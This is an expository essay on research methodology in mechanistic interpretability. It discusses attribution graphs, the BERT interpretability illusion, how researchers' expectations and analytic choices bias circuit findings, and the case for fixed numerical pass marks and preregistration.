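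The evidence is thinner for what the team calls, with a question mark, "confidence reduction features". These appear in late layers, become active just before a particular word is likely, and make that word *less* likely. The team says it often sees them and gives two examples, one for "Austin" and one for "rabbit". But the "rabbit" feature also makes the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely, so it might affect how the model divides the word into tokens rather than how confident the model is that the word is right.

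To count these features, researchers could check every late-layer feature on a large random sample of text and record how many meet both conditions. This would show how common the pattern is, but not what the features do. To test that, researchers could switch the features off and see whether the model becomes overconfident, meaning that words it considers 90 per cent likely are right much less than 90 per cent of the time.

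Lindsey and colleagues did make a count of this kind for another pattern. They had asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and found that the three graphs shared many features. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, although only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. They then took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, translated them, and measured

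overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in either version

The researchers compared the features shared by translations of the same paragraph with those shared by unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. They needed this baseline because some features are active on almost any text. Translations shared more features in the middle layers, and the effect was stronger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The claim no longer depended on three prompts the researchers had chosen, or on their labels for the features.

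*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also counts features across graphs, in order to trace how models represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. Across the graphs of 100 prompts, the features that best predicted a concept appeared between 6 and 21 times as often as a random feature, while much of the rest of the graph varied from prompt to prompt. A random feature is a fairly weak baseline, because most features are rarely active. A stricter test would use features that are as common in ordinary text as the predictive ones.

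*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses 1,000 graphs of short passages from Wikipedia. A language model rated the annotated graphs by how interesting they were, and the researchers looked at the top 10 and presented two. One passage described a highway that begins to follow "the North", which the model being studied continued with "Fork". Many river features were active although the passage hadn't mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This looks like another case of planning. But we can't estimate how common planning is from two interesting graphs in 1,000, because nobody checked the other 990 by hand. Someone could make that estimate by searching all the automatic annotations for features of words that the model had not yet written.

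### Guesses that a later tool could test

Several of the 2025 case studies ended in a guess because the graphs don't show why the model moves information from one token to another. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced QK attribution, a method for finding out why.

Each attention layer contains many attention heads, and each head gives every pair of tokens a score that determines how much one token draws on the other. Kamath and colleagues describe the activity at both tokens as a sum of features, using sparse autoencoders. The score then breaks up into contributions from pairs of features:

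score = Σᵢ Σⱼ a(i) × b(j) × w(i, j) + bias and error terms

Here a(i) is how active feature i is at the token the head attends from, b(j) is how active feature j is at the token it attends to, and w(i, j) is how strongly the head responds to that pair of features. The researchers can sort the terms by size to see which pairs contributed most to the head's attention.

This let the team test two earlier conjectures. One was that the model finds antonyms with "opposite heads", which reverse the meaning of a feature as they move it. For the French version of the "small" prompt, a limited set of heads carried the connections from "small" to "large". When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features that guided these heads, the model produced synonyms such as "faible" instead of "grand".

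The team's other conjecture was that, in multiple-choice questions, a "correct answer" feature marks the right option and attracts attention at the end of the prompt. They found such a feature in a question about the year the Second World War ended, and tested it by weakening it on the right option and adding it to wrong ones. They couldn't fully trace how the model decided which option was correct, because error nodes hid part of the calculation.

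These confirmations are stronger evidence than the usual agreement between a graph and its interpretation, because the team published its guesses before it had a tool that could test them. But they come from the same group studying the same model, and each rests mainly on one prompt.

A third expectation failed when the researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to work out a banana's colour and then compare that with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Some heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, so the researchers have some reason to think they found a general way the model checks statements, though they call this conclusion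 preliminary.

### Structure too striking to be chance

Counting only works once researchers know what to count. Before that, Olah and Jermyn want them to look for the signal of structure, a pattern in the observations that can't come from noise or the measuring method and so must reflect something in the object under study. They compare it to statistical significance. Researchers use a significance test to check whether chance could explain a result they were looking for, while the signal of structure applies to a pattern that nobody predicted but that is far too detailed for chance to explain.

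One of their examples is the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the image network that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied. Each connection between an earlier curve detector and a later one is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The positive weights form a curve when the two neurons respond most to curves at similar angles, and the weights are mostly negative when the angles are opposite. The pattern also rotates with the neurons' angles, which would not happen if the weights were random.

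In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected to this kind of evidence. A large network contains an enormous number of possible circuits, and he complained that researchers had picked out a few that made sense and told a story about each, without correcting for how many they could have picked. He thought the curve circuit was a great hypothesis, but one the published weights didn't establish. He also pointed to work by Ramanujan and colleagues, who got networks to perform tasks just by deleting unhelpful weights. If deletion alone can produce a working circuit, finding one in a large network is weaker evidence than it seems.

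Olah and Jermyn don't mention Casper, but their note contains a reply. In the seventeenth century Robert Hooke looked at cork through a microscope and saw cells. Even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and never reported them, the cells would still have been real. Selective reporting is a serious problem when chance would produce a result one time in twenty, but it hardly matters when chance would practically never produce the result, however many places someone looked.

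This reply works for the curve detectors. The weights are part of the network, so the pattern in them can't have come from an input image, as it can with saliency maps. Even Casper accepts that later work on these neurons left little room for doubt, but he objects that detecting curves is a simple task with an unsurprising solution.

But the reply shows only that something is there. Olah and Jermyn concede this, writing of the curve weights that "we could argue over interpretation". Hooke was partly wrong about what he had seen. He took the cells in cork to be channels for the plant's juices, and almost two centuries passed before biologists proposed that all plants and animals are made of cells. In InceptionV1, the weights ruled out chance, but researchers needed artificial curves and a hand-built copy of the circuit to show that the neurons detect curves and how they do it.

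An attribution graph is harder to judge than a set of weights, because its structure could come from the model, the prompt, the transcoder or the person who grouped the features. Finding "rabbit" and "habit" on a line break is too specific to be noise, but whether they are a plan is a question of interpretation. In Ma and Rui's models, information about a rhyme can be present on the newline without controlling it. Even intervention results can mislead in this way. Jacopin got a graph with the same shape as Anthropic's, flat at almost every token with a single tall spike, from models in which the newline had no effect on the rhyme.

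## How a researcher's expectations shape the result

A researcher who expected to find planning could easily have taken the spike in Jacopin's graph as confirmation. Expectations can also affect a study's result before there is a graph to interpret, because researchers have to choose the prompts, the parts of the network to inspect, the labels and the measure, and most of these choices have more than one sensible option.

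In 2011 the psychologists Simmons and colleagues used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices researchers make during a study. Their list, which Leavitt and Morcos quote, consists of routine decisions: whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, and which conditions to combine or compare. If researchers make each decision after seeing which option looks better, their decisions can drift towards the result they expected.

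### Choosing prompts and parts of the network

Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They succeed in about a quarter of their attempts, so ten published cases would mean roughly forty attempts. If the method works best where the computation is simple, readers who see only the successes will think the model is simpler than it is.

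Researchers can limit selective choice of examples by testing every case of a given kind. Patel and colleagues used a hundred Dallas-type questions, half of which cover all 50 American states, so they could not leave out an awkward state. But they chose this type of question because other researchers had already found a two-step circuit in it. The choice of model also matters. According to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training.

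Researchers decide whether to look at neurons, features, attention heads or the activity of a whole population of neurons. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whichever level first gave promising results. In their example from neuroscience, scientists could still read information about a task from a population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex after excluding those that individually responded to the task. A study of only the excluded neurons would have produced excellent examples but missed the information in the rest.

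The neurons easiest to describe may be ones the network doesn't need. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, a neuron's tendency to respond to one class of input, such as cats. The networks mostly performed as well without selective neurons, and sometimes better.

Choosing parts by their measured importance is less subjective, but it can select features that change from one training run to the next. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that many features whose removal has a large effect depend on the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of the autoencoder's training. These seed-dependent features mostly reproduce one dominant component of the model's activity.

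The number of parts creates a further difficulty, which a simple illustration makes clear. Suppose a researcher inspects 10,000 features, and chance alone makes 1 in 1,000 look meaningful. The expected number of false finds is

10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10

Ten false features are enough to fill a paper with figures, and each would look convincing by itself. Casper's objection to hand-picked circuits rests on the same arithmetic. How much the ten matter depends on how many features looked meaningful in total. They would be only about 2 per cent of 500 such features, but probably most of a set of 12.

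The false discovery rate is the expected share of selected findings that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses Model-X knockoffs to control this rate when selecting sparse-autoencoder features. For each feature, the method makes a decoy with the same statistical relations to the other features but no connection of its own to the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its decoy.

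The rate of 1 in 1,000 is invented. When researchers at Google measured how often people see a pattern in unrelated sentences, they found a much higher rate.

### The BERT illusion

BERT is a language model from 2018 that converts text into lists of numbers for other programs to use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether individual neurons in its last layer had meanings people could recognise. Following a common method, they ran many sentences through the model, picked a neuron and read the sentences that activated it most.

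The 624,712 sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the last layer's 768 numbers at a special token that stands for the whole sentence.

Neuron 221 seemed to have an obvious meaning on the Quora questions, where the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list suggested a clear but different concept. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

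To find out how general this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Some sets contained a neuron's top sentences. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons. The rest contained random sentences from one collection. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

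| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Arbitrary mixtures of neurons, which nobody would expect to represent concepts, produced patterns as often as individual neurons did. A pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. The last row, where 4 of 29 sets of random sentences appeared to have a pattern, is the closest to a measured chance rate. The sample is small, but at that rate 10,000 such sets would produce about 1,400 apparent patterns instead of ten.

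Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from using only BERT's activations, so the four collections occupy different regions of the model's activation space.

Another cause is that BERT puts similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they have something in common whatever the direction means. Someone trying to work out the meaning of "north" from the ten northernmost restaurants in Italy might conclude that it means dumplings. Doing the same in India would give a different answer that was just as consistent but also wrong. The researchers tested this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours.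 The match was closer for directions that the annotators had found meaningful.

The third cause is that the annotators sometimes saw patterns that may not have been there. The most sceptical of the six found 0.56 patterns per set, while the most generous found 1.6.

A few unusual sentences also kept reappearing among the top examples. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 per cent of Quora questions supplied 48 per cent of all top examples. These sentences can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers removed them.

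BERT's neurons still showed some consistent patterns. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of the pairings of a neuron with a common word showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activity rose. The trend held in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairings, far more than chance would produce. The words most often involved were ordinary, such as "can", "is" and "that", so a researcher looking for a concept like song titles would probably have missed these trends.

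### Labels for sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoder features are usually easier to label than neurons, but the examples that activate a feature most strongly can still mislead. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a language model label more than 500 features, using either the strongest examples or examples from the whole range of activation. Labels based on the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out text that didn't activate the feature, but they missed much of the text that activated it weakly. Labels based on the whole range covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A researcher who uses only the strongest examples to write and check a label won't see the weaker activations it fails to cover.

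Some labels fail more completely. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, labeled as web development instructions. Text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all, and a better label named the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", a category a linguist might hope to find in a language model, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

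A label can also fit every example of a feature and still describe other texts that don't activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) examined 1,347 features that had scored very well on a standard test of interpretability. A language model wrote new texts resembling each feature's examples. For 82 of the features (6 per cent), at least half of the new texts failed to activate the feature. Human judges who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79 per cent of the failures indistinguishable from real examples, so the new texts were rarely the problem. The low share of features that did this badly is fairly reassuring, but the researchers had already excluded about four fifths of their original sample, mostly because the features were rare or needed more context.

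Expectations influence labels so much because there are no known correct labels to check them against. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that different language models often give contradictory labels to the same feature, and that researchers typically check only about a hundred features by hand in autoencoders that have 16,384 or more.

### Choosing groups and measures

The groups in an attribution graph are not arbitrary. To test them, Patel and colleagues gave a language model a description of a group and ten snippets of text, and asked it which five activated features in the group. The model was right 82 per cent of the time for groups made by people, and about as often for groups made by another language model. For random groups it was right 55 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

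But features can form coherent groups in more than one way. Patel and colleagues used their language model to set how fine the groups should be, based on the prompt. On the Dallas question, it might merge several Southern states into one group and keep Texas separate. This makes sense to someone who expects a Texas step. Someone who suspected that the model under study was using a vague representation of the American South would want to group Texas with its neighbours, and that group would probably look coherent too. Grouping by hand takes one to two hours per graph, which discourages people from trying a different grouping.

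Researchers have similar freedom in choosing a measure. Hu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Nanda on activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. The results can vary with how researchers alter the prompt for one of the runs and how they measure the effect.

Researchers may not notice some of their choices. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied the automated scores that many papers use to compare sparse autoencoders. One language model labels a feature, and another judges how well the label predicts the feature's activity. The team varied the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the label and the label's wording. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design did, for all four types of score and both models tested.

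In the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in one score, while the design accounted for less than 7 per cent. Two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on that score and by 0.01 on another, so a team could honestly report a difference or no difference, whichever it favoured, by choosing which score to use. For three of the four scores, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, even though average scores hardly changed. A researcher who picks the best-labelled features for a case study may therefore be picking features that scored well by chance.

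A second illustration shows how quickly such choices add up. Suppose a researcher has to choose between two datasets, two layers, two metrics and two thresholds, and also has to decide whether to exclude outliers. Five two-way choices give

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 analyses

Suppose also that there is no real effect, that each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of finding one anyway, and that the 32 are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

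1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

so a researcher who tried them all would find a false effect about 81 per cent of the time.

Real analyses are not independent, because they use the same network and much of the same data. Two that differ only in a threshold will usually agree, so the second adds little chance of a new false result. The overall chance of a false result would still be 5 per cent if all 32 analyses always agreed, and 34 per cent if they were equivalent to eight independent ones. The true figure depends on the study and is hard to estimate for a case study that reports no significance test.

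A researcher can have this problem without running all 32 analyses. They may run what feels like one careful analysis but choose each step after looking at the data, when different data would have led them to choose differently. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* cites the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who called this the garden of forking paths.

### Stopping when the account satisfies

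Lindsey and colleagues count an investigation as successful when it yields "satisfying insight." That is a natural point to end an open-ended investigation, but an explanation the researcher expected will satisfy them sooner. Researchers look for a bug when a result surprises them, but start writing up an expected result without the same check. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had stopped after the Quora questions, they would have concluded that neuron 221 responds to song titles.

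Stopping early can also hide problems with an intervention. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in a small Qwen model whose top examples were disclaimers about being an AI. Normally, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Weakening the feature made disclaimers rarer, as one would expect of a disclaimer feature, and many researchers would have stopped there. But strengthening it also made them rarer. At a moderate strength the model sometimes answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at the highest strength the disclaimers disappeared.

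This example was itself selected. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features with a test they had fixed in advance, they found no other clean switch. They think the test could hardly have found one, because the model's writing had already deteriorated at the strengths where its style changed. The usual checks for broken text, which detect loops and odd lengths, had missed this deterioration, even in some settings where the variety of the model's vocabulary had fallen to a third of normal.

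A researcher can also keep working but weaken the claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* warns that, unless researchers set a numerical standard beforehand, a failed claim can quietly become a weaker one that passes.

### Cherry-picking, selection and perception

Critics often use "cherry-picking" to mean three different things. A researcher may deliberately show examples they know are unrepresentative. They may honestly present only their successes because the failures taught them nothing. Or they may see support for their idea in examples that don't support it.

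*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, warns of "cherry-picked" achievements and "human-imposed narratives", but nobody seems to have measured how common deliberate cherry-picking is in the field. The closest evidence concerns counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed an automated decision, such as how much more income would have secured a loan. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that outside auditors can't reliably detect deliberate selection from quality scores. The scores often vary more between random seeds than between honest and selected explanations, and selection sometimes improves them. If this carries over to circuits, readers could not expect to spot cherry-picking from the published examples.

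Some researchers have reported how selective their examples are. Lindsey and colleagues gave their rough success rate, and Patel and colleagues stated how many Wikipedia graphs they had searched to find their two examples. Random samples avoid this selection, so they are better evidence of what is typical than any number of striking examples. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features and found the features significantly easier to interpret.

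Researchers have only partly measured biased perception. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that people see patterns in random sentences and differ greatly in how readily they do so. But their annotators had no particular pattern to look for and didn't know which sentences were top examples, so the experiment measured a general readiness to see patterns, not the effect of a specific expectation. The belief that expectations distort what interpretability researchers see is inferred from psychology. The inference is reasonable because these researchers are people reading ambiguous material, but the size of the effect is unknown. Someone could measure it without much difficulty by showing two groups of annotators the same examples for a vague feature, telling only one group that the feature lies between "Dallas" and "say Austin", and counting how many people in each group label it "Texas".

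## Turning a hunch into a test fixed in advance

Researchers running the experiment with the "Texas" label would know beforehand that equal use of "Texas" by both groups of annotators would count against the idea, because the expectation would have made no difference. Few hunches about neural networks are this testable at first, so researchers usually have to rewrite them before an experiment can prove them wrong.

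### Four versions of one hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos demonstrate the rewriting on a popular idea, that networks depend on neurons which respond selectively to one feature, such as curves.

Their "very weak" version calls these neurons the "foundation" of how a network functions. No experiment could refute this, because nobody can say what a network would look like if selective neurons were not its foundation.

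The "weak" version adds the prediction that if selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. This prediction could be false but rarely would be, because some neurons will look selective by chance and the hypothesis doesn't specify how many to expect. It also doesn't account for the possibility that selective neurons exist but the network doesn't need them.

The "average" version adds a causal test, so the claim is now about what the neurons do. If the network needs selectivity to reach its best accuracy, switching off selective neurons should lower that accuracy. But switching off other neurons might lower it just as much, so a drop is only modest support for the claim.

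The "strong" version makes the prediction more specific and adds a rival hypothesis. Switching off a curve neuron should reduce accuracy on images that contain curves, and switching off a more selective neuron should reduce it more. The rival hypothesis is that the network represents curves as a direction, a combination of many neurons. If so, removing the direction should reduce accuracy more than removing a single neuron. In an invented example, if removing the most selective neuron lowers accuracy on round objects by 1 percentage point and removing the direction lowers it by 6, the result supports the rival hypothesis.

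Even the strong version doesn't say how much larger the damage must be. A direction may also carry more of the network's activity than a single neuron does, so a fair test would include a random direction that carries as much activity as the one being tested. Leavitt and Morcos say that this version separates necessity from sufficiency, but both experiments remove something, so they can only test necessity.

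The poem study could go through the same steps. "Claude plans its rhymes" is almost as vague as "foundation". A stronger version would predict that adding a word's feature at the newline changes the rhyme more often than adding it at later tokens. If Claude improvises instead, adding the feature should have an effect only near the end of the line. The researchers would also have to decide in advance how many poems to try and whether "hare" counts as a success when the target word is "rabbit".

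### What Anthropic fixed beforehand

Lindsey and colleagues set no pass mark for their case studies, but they made two partial commitments. They chose their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions. They also "endeavored" to run their validation experiments only after identifying the cases they wanted to study.

The first commitment stops researchers from rescuing a failed prediction by moving a few features into the "Texas" group and trying again. But it doesn't correct a label they chose because they expected to find Texas.

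The second commitment stops researchers from picking cases because the interventions worked. If a team intervened on a hundred prompts and wrote up the ten cleanest results, the agreement between graph and experiment would be weak evidence for the graphs. Researchers can still favour cases with appealing graphs, or drop a case when its interventions fail. We can't tell how often that happened from the reported success rate of about a quarter, which is the share of prompts that gave satisfying insight, not the share of graphs that passed an intervention test.

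Neither commitment covers the strength of an intervention or the layer at which it stops, and the team adjusted both. For some predictions, committing in advance would also add nothing, because they could not have failed. The method holds activity at its altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer are guaranteed to match the graph.

### Four numerical pass marks

Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, committed to much more in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. His first network is a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 weights. It reads strings of three kinds of bracket and outputs how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the string is still valid. McCann's explanation, called a specification, assigns a job to every part of the network. Before the analysis, he set four numerical thresholds that the specification had to meet.

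| What the mark compares | Pass mark | Original network | Four retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (average divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | three pass, one fails |
| Weights (largest mean squared error after alignment) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing a component's activity (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
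| Predicted and measured damage from removing a component (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | same measurement as the row above |

On the original network, the explanation met three thresholds and narrowly missed the one for outputs. The network had to give the correct answer a probability of roughly 99.99 per cent, and it gave about 99.98. Most of the error came from nesting depth, where the network splits its probability between neighbouring depths. McCann reported a near miss and did not change the threshold.

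The three passes provide no evidence, as McCann himself points out. He built the specification from the network's own weights, so the weights had to match it. The correlations were near 1 because the method for predicting each effect is mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the measurement, apart from small numerical errors.

The original plan was more demanding. McCann had intended to compile a handwritten algorithm into a separate set of weights, but the software was unavailable. He had also intended to predict the effects with attribution patching, which estimates them quickly from the slope of the network's error. Both replacements were reasonable, but they meant that the explanation could no longer fail three of the tests. He also changed a training penalty that would have made the output mark impossible to reach, and tested 10 million samples instead of 100 million. The paper calls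 the penalty change the project's "one deviation" from the plan, although it discloses the others too.

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, argues that an advance plan does not help readers judge how demanding a test was if researchers may deviate from it. McCann's project partly supports him, because the tests became easier while the thresholds stayed the same. But readers can see this only because they can compare the result with the plan.

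The marks became real tests when McCann applied the explanation to four more networks of the same design. These shared the first network's input and output weights, but he trained their other weights from different random starting points. The new networks behaved much like the original, but their weights were far from matching and the predicted effects of changing components were badly wrong.

McCann says this failure led to the paper's main finding, that separately trained networks store similar information in coordinates rotated relative to each other. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another network's activity less accurately than a constant average would. With a single rotation fitted on one batch of data, it worked almost as well as it did on its own network. Rotation also restored most of the autoencoder's accuracy across nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m,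 a small public language model.

He credits two more findings to clear failures. The first is that attribution patching is unreliable. Even in the best of five networks, its estimates correlated at only 0.585 with the measured effects. The second came from a search for a rotation that would align both weights and activity, in which the weight error never fell below about 0.26, some 260 times the passing threshold.

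This is McCann's own account of how the discoveries came about, and the autoencoder's failure on other networks might have led him to the rotation even without any pass marks. But without a pass mark of 0.99, he could easily have described a correlation of 0.6 as broad agreement and moved on.

### Saying what the test assumes

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold before a measured effect can be credited to one proposed cause. In the Dallas study, for example, the swap shows how Claude normally finds a capital, but only if inserting "California" features doesn't trigger a process that Claude wouldn't otherwise use.

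Lin and Liu began with ten papers, which one person coded using evidence from the main text. They chose the papers to cover four kinds of method and several well-known venues, so the counts don't estimate how common a practice is in the field. None of the ten had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score, such as the effect of removing a component, as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, and three more did so partially. The other two, both written to criticise methods, kept validation scores separate from causal support.

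Two people then independently coded 30 papers. They recorded what kind of claim each paper made, whether it stated its assumptions, whether it offered a test that could refute the claim, and whether it used a validation score in place of assumptions. None of the 30 had a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

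The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract rarely reveals whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The ten-paper audit is better evidence on this point, even though it is smaller. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer 57 per cent of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 42 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

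κ = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

where 1 would be perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as further evidence that papers state their assumptions unclearly. That may be so, but vague coding rules or the lack of full texts would have the same effect.

Their proposal doesn't depend on the exact counts. They ask authors to:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
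- name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them;
- test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes without it, or say what finding would count against it;
- discuss what would remain of the conclusion if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate. The fourth request is the hardest to satisfy with stock phrases because it requires authors to describe a result they would not want.

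### A fixed mark on a poor measure

Setting a threshold in advance doesn't improve the metric it applies to. Olah and Jermyn warned about the danger of a poor metric, and a threshold could add to that danger by making the metric seem more authoritative.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on choices that a plan would fix. Mahale studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. He combined published options for finding the responsible circuit in 15,840 ways, of which 7,561 produced a circuit, and translated each circuit into a short statement about the model. Pairs of these analyses led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement was that the early layers were responsible, and the next most common was that the late layers were.

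A researcher could register any one of these analyses, follow the plan exactly and report a result that an equally careful colleague would contradict. The measure used to evaluate the circuits mattered more than any other single choice, but 59 per cent of pairs of analyses that used the same measure still disagreed. The study covers only one model and one task, so the rate may differ for others.

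Mahale had also registered his own study, and had drafted two abstracts so that he could not present either outcome as a surprise. Even so, one of his planned comparisons was misleading. Overall, the statements from real circuits were less stable than those from random circuits of matching sizes, but when he compared circuits of the same size, the real ones were more stable. This happened because every very large random circuit gave the same statement. He reported that the planned hypothesis had failed and explained why readers should not trust the direction of the overall difference.

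Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the measure as well as the explanation. McCann made a decoy by blurring the part of his network that reports nesting depth, and the divergence in outputs rose nearly a thousandfold. This shows that his output measure can detect at least one serious fault. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes comparing the chosen components with others of the same kind, from the same layers and of equal general importance. If the others produce the same effect, the result is not specific evidence for the proposed mechanism.

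A plan can also say when a measurement doesn't count. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied how a small language model learns a rule about pronouns and then stops following it. They registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed and 12 failed. They called the other eight unscoreable because a measuring instrument had failed its check or an intervention had damaged unrelated abilities. Without that category, they would have had to count broken measurements as evidence for or against their ideas.

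### Registering only the confirming step

Critics say preregistration, which means recording a dated plan for a study before running it, is poorly suited to fast, open-ended research. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the case for and against it in natural language processing as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One asks how researchers could have foreseen which properties of a multilingual model would be interesting. He also fears that preregistration would reward safe hypotheses, let people claim ideas before doing the work, and make them defend predictions they had announced in public.

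Much of the burden Søgaard and colleagues describe comes from requiring reviewers to approve a plan before the project starts. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art* distinguishes this form of registration from archiving a plan publicly, which needs no approval. Søgaard and colleagues would require reviewed registration only where a false result could do serious harm. A case study offered as evidence that a medical system is safe would probably need it, but a laboratory note about rhymes would not.

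In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2021) suggest registering only the follow-up study that tests a hypothesis found through exploration. That study needs new data because the same data can't both suggest a hypothesis and test it, as *Preregistration of exploratory research* notes in discussing biomedicine.

Some recent studies do this with little paperwork. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which looks for intermediate values inside language models, labels every analysis by what the researchers had fixed beforehand. An analysis counts as preregistered if they saved its thresholds in a dated version of their code before running it. Other labels mark pilots, exploratory analyses, and later ideas for which the researchers wrote down a decision rule before seeing the result. They recorded a gain of 6.4 points on altered maths problems as "unclear" because the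 threshold was 8.25.

Researchers can also add to the plan as the project proceeds. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines automated tests of feature labels, registered several successive sets of follow-up experiments. The researchers added the outcomes without changing the rules, and listed separately what they had not registered.

Researchers who announce a prediction in advance can still report that it failed. Mayner did so in the title of an experiment note from the interpretability company Goodfire, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, after the method he had favoured in his preregistration failed. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, expected a measure of geometric twisting to be higher along directions that correspond to active features. It was lower, so the prediction counted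 as "falsified" under the rule he had fixed beforehand. He leaves the cause open because the plan could only decide whether the prediction was right.

Evidence from other fields on whether registration works is mixed. *Preregistration in practice*, a comparison of psychology studies, cites a finding that 44 per cent of reviewed and registered reports had positive results, compared with 96 per cent of unregistered publications. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* found a much smaller gap, with positive results in 81 per cent of registered studies and 97 per cent of unregistered ones, but only 26 of its 515 studies were registered. *The Uptake of Preregistration* found a negligible difference in sports science, where more than two thirds of registered studies included a hypothesis missing from their plan. These comparisons don't show that registration caused any of the differences, because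 people who register may also choose riskier hypotheses.

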